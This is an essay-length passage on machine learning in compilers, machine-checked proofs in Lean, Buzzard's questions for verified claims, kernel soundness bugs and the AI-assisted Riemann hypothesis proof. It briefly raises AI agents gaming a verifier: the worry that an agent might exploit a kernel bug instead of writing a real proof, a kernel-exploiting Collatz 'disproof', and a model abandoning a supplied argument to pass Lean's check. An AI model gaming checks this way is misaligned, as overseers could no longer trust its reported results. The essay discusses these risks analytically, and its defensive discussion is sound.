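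A network could also replace the legality check. In *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025) trained one to predict whether a set of changes to a program's loops is legal. Of the changes it classified as legal, 92 percent were, so in a working compiler 8 of every 100 changes it approved could break the program. Tiwari and colleagues use it only while training another network to choose good changes, where an occasional mistake does little harm, and keep the exact check for actual use. The second network completed nearly twice as many training steps in a day, but the programs it optimised ran about 4 percent slower than those optimised by a network trained with exact checks.

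### What engineers lose

Letting a neural network make the inlining decision takes nothing from someone who needs only correct results, because the old cost and threshold never supported correctness. But it makes it harder for an engineer to find out why a program has become larger or slower. If Clang's old heuristic gave a call a cost of 230 against a threshold of 225, the engineer could see that the call had narrowly missed being inlined and look for the instructions that raised the cost. With the network, the engineer can change the 11 inputs and see how the decision changes, but there is no threshold to look up. Trofin and colleagues openly accepted this and dropped human comprehensibility as a goal.

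Readable reasons for an optimisation were often poor guides to whether it would make code faster. Xu and colleagues ran the human-written versions of their 19 optimisations on the same generated programs and found 288 failures. None was an illegal change, and 287 made the code slower by the simulator's estimate. One of these optimisations replaces a shift and a truncation with a single comparison. This normally saves work, but if another part of the program needs the result of the shift, the compiler has to keep the shift, and the comparison is slower than the truncation it replaced. The argument for the rule was sound and easy to follow, but it didn't account for the surrounding code.

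Measurement can replace some of these arguments. Anyone can compile a program twice and compare the sizes, which is partly why Trofin and colleagues began with size. Speed is harder to measure because it varies between runs and machines, so the AlphaDev team timed its final routines on 100 machines to reduce the noise. For some choices, engineers already have little besides measurement to guide them. GCC has hundreds of optimisation settings that interact in ways that are hard to understand. *WarmTuner* (Qiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a good combination for each program by compiling and running it repeatedly. Across 30 programs, the tuned versions ran on average 1.73 times as fast as those compiled with GCC's standard high setting. An engineer can confirm such a gain on the same machine but can't tell from it which settings to keep when the program changes.

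When a network causes a regression, Trofin and colleagues propose adding the problem program to the training data and retraining. If that fails, they suggest that engineers guess what information the network lacks and add it as an input, and call in a machine-learning expert as a last resort. In 2021 the team had little experience with such repairs. If a product is about to ship, engineers can go back to an earlier network or to the handcrafted heuristic for the affected part of the program. They might also train a network on that part alone and use it only there, which could remove the problem without anyone learning the cause.

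## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians also use Lean, which checked Trivet's proofs about compiler changes, to check theorems of all kinds. In theorem proving, the output is itself a justification, because an outsider can check a proof step by step. But a proof may now run to millions of lines, so a person needs a machine to check it, and still has to make sure that the theorem it proves is the one people intended.

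### From human tricks to search

The first theorem provers imitated human methods. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which worked backwards from its goal. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. A few years later, Herbert Gelernter's geometry program at IBM consulted a diagram, as geometry students do. If two angles were unequal in the diagram, the program didn't try to prove them equal.

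Anyone could read these rules, but they were never the grounds for accepting a theorem. A badly drawn diagram could make Gelernter's program miss a proof but not accept an invalid one, because each step still had to follow from the axioms. Losing readable heuristics therefore mattered less to an auditor in theorem proving than in chess, as long as the proofs remained checkable.

In 1965 Alan Robinson replaced such tricks with a single rule, *resolution*, in what he called a machine-oriented logic. From the clauses p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ r, the rule derives q ∨ r. If p is false, q must be true, and if p is true, r must be true. To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it derives the empty clause, the same contradiction that ends a SAT proof.

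A descendant of this method solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 60 years. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". Ordinary truth values satisfy it. If x is false and y is true, n(x + y) is false and n(x + n(y)) is true, so their sum is true and its negation is false, which is x. The hard part was to show that every system obeying the three equations also obeys all the other Boolean laws. In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of replacing equals with equals. The proof was short enough for people to check by hand, although nothing in EQP's search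 resembled the way a mathematician would have looked for it.

In 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's methods to Lean. A neural network suggests proof steps, a search explores them, and the network trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean. By 2026 language models were writing both the formal statements and the proofs, and some of these proofs were far too long for anyone to check by hand.

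### Why the kernel need not trust the prover

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking statements and proofs in a formal language. It separates a theorem's statement from its proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* gives the example `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`. The statement, `2 = 2`, comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof.

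In Lean, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Suppose f is such a function, and g turns any proof of q into a proof of r. To prove that p implies r, take any proof h of p and form g(f(h)). A checker only has to confirm that the pieces fit together:

- h is a proof of p, so f can take it as input.
- f(h) is a proof of q, so g can take it as input.
- g(f(h)) is a proof of r, as required.

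If a language model wrote f(g(h)) instead, the check would fail at g(h), because g needs a proof of q and h is a proof of p.

Lean's *kernel* performs this check. Users rarely write out such functions by hand. Instead they use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and construct the function. As with SAT certificates, it doesn't matter how a tactic or a language model found the proof, because the kernel checks the result. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes the kernel as small and notes that users can export proofs and check them independently. A reader has to trust only the kernel, the computer it runs on, the axioms, and the statement with all its definitions. Lean's standard axioms are the axiom of choice and two technical rules about when to treat things as equal.

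### Buzzard's four questions

An announcement that "the proof is checked in Lean" can still mislead. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask first, especially about AI-generated code:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
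4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. He writes it in Lean as

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This statement is false, though it looks right. The natural numbers (ℕ) in Lean include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but it would reject any attempted proof. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

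Someone would eventually notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded 0 but accidentally also required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, so a short proof compiles and the kernel correctly verifies a theorem of no interest. A faulty SAT encoding can go unnoticed in the same way.

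A Lean expert can usually judge a statement by reading it, as with the Fermat example. But the statement may need definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, but new ones may not have been read by any human. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

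The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. Many of them define the sporadic groups, exceptional cases that belong to no general family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the list lacked a sporadic group, for example, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list could leave the statement provable, because the theorem would then exclude less.

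In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. It had described the code as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when OpenAI published them. He had no reason to expect the other tests to fail, but for many papers nobody had yet run them. Three papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error.

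Answering the second question can require powerful hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that it had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

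The third question arises because a library can redefine its terms. An author could define a new "RiemannHypothesis" that is true for a trivial reason and then prove that. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Buzzard recommends a tool called Comparator for this question and the next. According to Lean's guide to Comparator, one file, the challenge, contains the theorem with a gap such as "sorry" in place of a proof. A second file contains the proposed solution, and a list specifies which axioms the proof may use. If someone other than the prover writes the challenge file, the prover cannot influence what the theorem means.

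### The kernel bugs of July 2026

A kernel can have a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a false statement. Lean's developers fixed two in one week in the summer of 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

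The second bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no "sorry" and Lean accepted it, but only because it relied on a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

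A proof exploiting this bug could get past even Comparator. A separately written kernel, nanoda, did not have the bug. However, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, according to the release notes for the repair (2026). Using two kernels protects very well against accidents, because two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it protects less well against someone who looks for a separate mistake in each. KataGo, despite its long record, likewise lost to an opponent that researchers had trained to beat it.

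In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that few soundness bugs turned up until AI models became very good at finding them. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to. He still thought the real remedy was a checker that is itself proven correct, as some SAT checkers are, and he wrote one called con-leche.

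### The Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche was new when it faced its most important test. For numbers s with a real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at -2, -4, -6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as it can to a standard estimate.

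The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the language model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note instead of a readable paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the code as 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, but not for the broader families that the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often covers.

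By the end of the first day, two independent kernels had accepted the complete proof, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the result. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers Buzzard's questions one by one:

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
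|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron |

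The formal statement was unusually easy to trust. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported adding it to Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have tailored it to this one. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not 1, and s is not -2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which caused the problem in Buzzard's Fermat example, so the formula uses n + 1 to give exactly -2, -4, -6, …. The statement excludes 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

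A reader may still wonder whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. One follow-up result helps because its statement uses divisor sums and logarithms instead of that function. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n) for every whole number n above 5,040. For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. The combined proof passed a full run of Comparator.

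Outsiders did much of the checking. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them. The theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them and found no errors. Rubinstein's scripts are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

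Volunteers also found that some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Relying on the kernel alone is sound in principle, but it is one reason they ran several kernels. They checked an exported copy of the proof that contains no executable code, so a malicious program in the original files could not have interfered. The two verified checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

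The slowest tests took longer than a day. Maier notes that on the morning of 22 November the official Comparator run on the main proof had not finished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. On 26 November Rubinstein completed such a run on a much shorter version of the proof with the same theorem statements, and all six kernels accepted that version.

Alpöge chose not to publish a written account, which caused some confusion about its length. His note mentioned a draft by Claude of over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his later admission on X that this was a joke, "I find big number extremely hilarious". Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), Alpöge said that he had not invented the pages but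 that such a long text was unsuitable as a written proof. He apologised for the joke and stressed that he was not withdrawing the result. The checkers had used only the Lean code, so the draft's length did not affect their work.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempt at the same problem, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. Masullo's draft was written in the language mathematicians normally use to persuade one another, but it gave an outsider much weaker grounds for believing the theorem than the 17 million lines of machine-checked proof did, even though nobody had read those lines.

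### When the prose and the proof differ

Alpöge published no written proof that could differ from his code. OpenAI released both a paper and Lean code for its proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check does not cover the paper.

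The first example is an exercise to show that p(x) = x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is at least -1. The language model GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof and asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorization (x - 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because it equals -1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x - 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and the code compiled, but the supplied argument was still wrong.

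A correct argument can also be lost when a model formalises it. Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to formalise a proof that if a symmetric table of numbers is multiplied by itself, the diagonal entries of the result add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero. The model skipped that step and added up the squares of all the original entries. For a table with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the sum is a² + 2b² + c², which is never negative.

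An AI system translating a proof can depart from the original argument because it revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and that test doesn't reward keeping the argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

In the Navier-Stokes case, one mismatch concerns a lemma that solves Nφ = F, where N measures how a function changes in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its first m derivatives. In OpenAI's paper, this bound requires control of m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

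The difference comes from how quickly the terms of a sum shrink. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Each extra derivative of F that is controlled makes the high-frequency terms smaller by one power of |k|, and solving the equation loses one power. With four extra derivatives, the terms therefore shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which has a finite sum over r. The Lean version uses five extra derivatives, one more than necessary, so its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴. The paper's estimate therefore implies the Lean one, but not the other way round.

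A second mismatch is larger. The paper uses a published theorem to bound an expression involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean code does not use that theorem, and the bound it proves contains an extra quantity.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. No method can therefore work perfectly for every text, but it is still possible to compare a particular lemma with its formal version. They did so themselves, and GPT-6 Astra helped point out the discrepancies.

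Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can blow up can ignore the mismatches, because the weaker Lean lemmas were enough to prove the theorem. But the kernel never checked the paper's four-derivative estimate, so a mathematician who wants to reuse it can rely only on the written argument, which someone still has to read.

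## Whether a verified proof still lacks something

If someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62. A programmer can express the problem as a formula with one variable for each of the 108 places where a domino could lie. A SAT solver will report that the formula has no solution and supply a certificate. Anyone who checks the certificate learns that the dominoes cannot cover the board, but not why. A short argument explains it. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other.

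The colour argument also works for every larger board with an even number of squares per side, while the certificate covers only this one. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have the equivalent of the certificate but not yet of the colour argument. Some mathematicians and philosophers see this as a gap in the justification itself, while others think the justification is complete and only the explanation is missing.

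### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

This dispute began long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand configurations. A computer then confirmed that no such map could contain any of them. The computation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

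In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that this was a new kind of proof. His argument has three premises:

1. A proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that each step follows.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. Mathematicians who accept that part therefore rely on evidence that the computer worked properly, as a physicist relies on evidence about an instrument.

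So either the theorem had no proof, or mathematicians had started to count experiments as part of a proof. Tymoczko accepted the theorem and concluded that the concept of proof had changed. He imagined Martians who came to trust a genius called Simon so completely that they wrote "Simon says" in place of an argument. He thought citing a computer was similar, except that people had good evidence that computers are reliable.

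Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that mathematicians had always relied on such evidence. Any proof with a long calculation depends on whoever did the calculation. Even a mathematician working alone has to trust, by page 300, a memory of having checked page 12. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so readers no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem, though they still could not survey the cases.

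Surveying a proof is also not enough to understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls his first term as a graduate student in 1985. His adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

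### The demand for intelligible proofs

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede ask for more than surveyability. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published in December 2026, argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

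1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it alone.
2. People can check an ordinary proof only if they understand it, since it leaves out steps and relies on background knowledge.
3. Nobody understands the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So that proof does not give anyone the kind of reason that proofs are supposed to give.

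The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary proofs to this one. A formal proof leaves nothing out, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that a machine can check one without understanding it. If people can run that check on their own computers, they have a reason to accept the result that does not depend on an author's word, even if they do not follow the proof. To reach their conclusion, De Toffoli and Duede would need to show that relying on a proof checker also amounts to taking someone's word.

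The Association for Human Mathematics objects on different grounds. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued on the day of the announcement, it complains that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. Normally, if colleagues doubt a step in a proof, the author has to explain the step, repair it or withdraw the paper. Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the Riemann proof, so nobody could question him about them in the usual way.

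The association added that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. That claim was out of date within a day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote "We hereby certify" that the statement and the proof were correct. They vouched for the theorem's correctness, which is what matters to anyone who wants to rely on it, but nobody could yet vouch for the ideas. The association also fears that scientists will have to entrust their work to machines that companies control. This is a serious worry about finding proofs but much less so about checking them, because the checkers are public and volunteers ran them on university computers.

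Another complaint is that proving a theorem is weaker evidence of a person's insight than it used to be. The mathematician David Bessis settled a well-known conjecture in his field, but he considers the new definition that made the solution possible the greater achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he argues that mathematicians could reward theorems because a hard theorem was reliable evidence of a new concept. He calls solving a big conjecture "a cryptographic proof" that someone had made such an advance.

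AI has broken that link, according to Bessis. He cites Daniel Litt's assessment of AI answers to ten research questions that a group of mathematicians set in February 2026. Litt thought the combined attempts had solved between six and eight correctly. He could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, but in the AI solutions they were often "completely unclear". The human authors also tended to invent useful objects and terms, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Much stronger models have since replaced those. If the pattern persists, a new theorem will no longer guarantee a new idea, but a verified proof will still be just as good a reason to believe the theorem.

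### Why a repeatable check may be enough

Before a journal publishes a proof, it normally sends the paper to a few experts, whose reports stay private. Fortnow notes in *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that these referees have to judge whether the proof contains enough detail, and that they often accept one with small errors the author can fix. A reader can repeat their work only by refereeing the paper again. With a Lean proof, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the whole check, and a suspicious reader can use a different checker or write one. Readers who don't want to rely on other people's word for a proof should prefer this to refereeing.

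Experts also believe many theorems whose proofs they have not followed. Fortnow has spent his career in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, but he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of the field's central results. By that theorem, proofs can be rewritten so that a checker who reads only a few random symbols will probably notice any error. He also gave up on Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem, even though he had heard the researchers who proved both results explain them. He writes that sometimes you have to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians trust one another outside their own fields, but stress that each could in principle go back and check. A reader can also check any single line of the Riemann proof by opening it in Lean to see what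 it assumes and what it establishes.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published on the site Proofs and Prompts, the Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when compelled. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but human sceptics also learn from their own resistance. Friedman takes an example from Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute this by picturing a third point will end up convinced of it, an experience nobody has when the sceptic's role is left to a program.

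Friedman is right about what the reader misses, but whether the reader is deferring to an authority depends on whether they checked the proof themselves. People who saw in the news that Lean had accepted the Riemann proof took someone's word for it, as with any theorem in the news. Those who compiled the code and ran two separate checkers relied on instruments they could test, which is how Tymoczko distinguished computers from Simon. They still don't know why the hypothesis is true, but they have better grounds for believing it than most readers have for believing a refereed theorem.

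Even before AI, mathematicians sometimes proved a theorem without gaining much insight into why it was true. Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof of the PCP theorem more than ten years after the first one, but nobody needed to wait for hers to believe the theorem. Fortnow doubts that formalisation adds much "besides certainty", and asks whether a Lean proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field, would satisfy someone who couldn't understand it. It probably wouldn't satisfy a complexity theorist, who wants methods for the next problem. But it would settle whether P equals NP, and an auditor checking correctness needs only that certainty.

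### Could the same proof be clearer?

A proof may give no insight because the theorem is complicated or because the author wrote the proof badly. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) approaches this question through software. In a PhD completed in 1988, Stan Letovsky studied how programmers understand code and built a system that searched programs for patterns from a library and replaced each one it recognised with a library call. He hoped the shorter program would be easier to follow because it used terms the reader already knew.

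He suggests measuring proofs the same way, by their length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof that uses the word "prime" is short for readers who know the word, but longer for beginners, who also need the definition. An AI system can make a proof needlessly long by repeating a pattern many times instead of giving it a name. There may be an equivalent proof that people would find much clearer, and a program could search for it by rewriting the original without changing what it proves.

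Letovsky also compares the complaints about unreadable proofs to the way people raise the standard for intelligence whenever a program passes a test of it. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because mathematicians did not invent the demand for proofs people can understand to keep machines out. Tymoczko asked for surveyable proofs in 1979, and Sipser asked his student for the intuition behind a human proof in 1985.

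The Riemann proof gave Letovsky's proposal an unplanned test. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument took up only about 6.6 percent of the original proof. The rest built tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. Volunteers tried to shrink the code by automatically deleting everything the final theorems did not use, but they could remove at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Alpöge had written, in a post that Landymore quotes, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

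A rewrite showed that he was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Nearly all the original code had been in use, but organising the argument differently made most of it unnecessary.

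Sernau's team also published an edition for human readers, with a clearer structure and many explanations. It has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact edition. So a proof's comprehensibility can't depend only on its length relative to a library. Someone who wants to learn the argument may prefer a longer version that proves a useful intermediate result separately, even if a shorter proof skips it.

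### How quickly people digest machine proofs

The Robbins problem gives the longest record of what happens after a machine finds a proof. In 1996 the program EQP showed that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, and its proof was a chain of equations with deeply nested brackets. Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c, so readers knew what to look for in the machine's calculation. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revised proof for human readers. Louis Kauffman later rewrote the argument in a notation that shows each negation as a box around its contents, which makes repeated patterns easier to see. The proof became readable within a few years, although it never became as illuminating as the two-colour argument about the chessboard.

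Thirty years later, the same process took days. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the version of the SAT problem in which each clause has three literals. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms reduce the exponent from n to some fraction of n. According to the hypothesis, there is a limit to this, a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no such limit exists. Its algorithm has an exponent proportional to

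n × log log n / √(log n).

The expression after n eventually falls below any fixed fraction, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It falls to 1/2 only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, far more than any computer could store. The result overturned an assumption behind much of complexity theory, but it has no practical use for checking chips.

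Fortnow described the response in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), two days after the announcement. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted their own proofs, which aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's for understanding the result. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a new consequence for another part of the theory. OpenAI had arranged for three leading specialists, including the two who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study the proof. Fortnow had not verified it himself but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

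In its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) states that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm without human input and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Hexagon, the online archive that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". By late November, Siggy, a blogger with a physics doctorate, was outlining the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

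A week later, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page proof that depends on no other paper. They say the main ideas are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions. Writing a new, shorter proof is much better evidence of understanding than saying that one understands the old one, because a mathematician who had only memorised OpenAI's steps could not have done it.

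Language models can also rewrite a proof on request. According to an October blog post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, and enlightening write-ups "will take time", even though Fortnow had asked Claude for a better version of one paper and got it. A rewrite in ordinary prose also needs its own check, as OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper did. Sernau's rewrite avoided this problem because it was in Lean.

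### The Riemann proof after two weeks

Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about the flow of ideal fluids first, a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier-Stokes equations second, and the Riemann proof last.

Readers have since worked out its broad shape. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, which maps fourteen components, most of the difficulty lies in one estimate. It limits certain sums over prime numbers to x to the power 1/2 + 9ε throughout long ranges of x, where ε can be as small as one likes. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, which would violate the hypothesis, these sums would grow roughly as fast as x to the power 0.6. With ε at 0.01, the estimate allows only a power of 0.59, so the zero cannot exist. The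 same reasoning, with a smaller ε, excludes every zero with real part greater than 1/2. A symmetry of the zeta function then excludes those with real part less than 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros.

People can follow this part much like any other argument in number theory. The estimate is far harder to follow, and the guides to it still have gaps. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft with the help of Claude and two other AI tools. It works through the simplest case in full and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but it reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A reader who wants to know why these hold has to go back to the Lean code.

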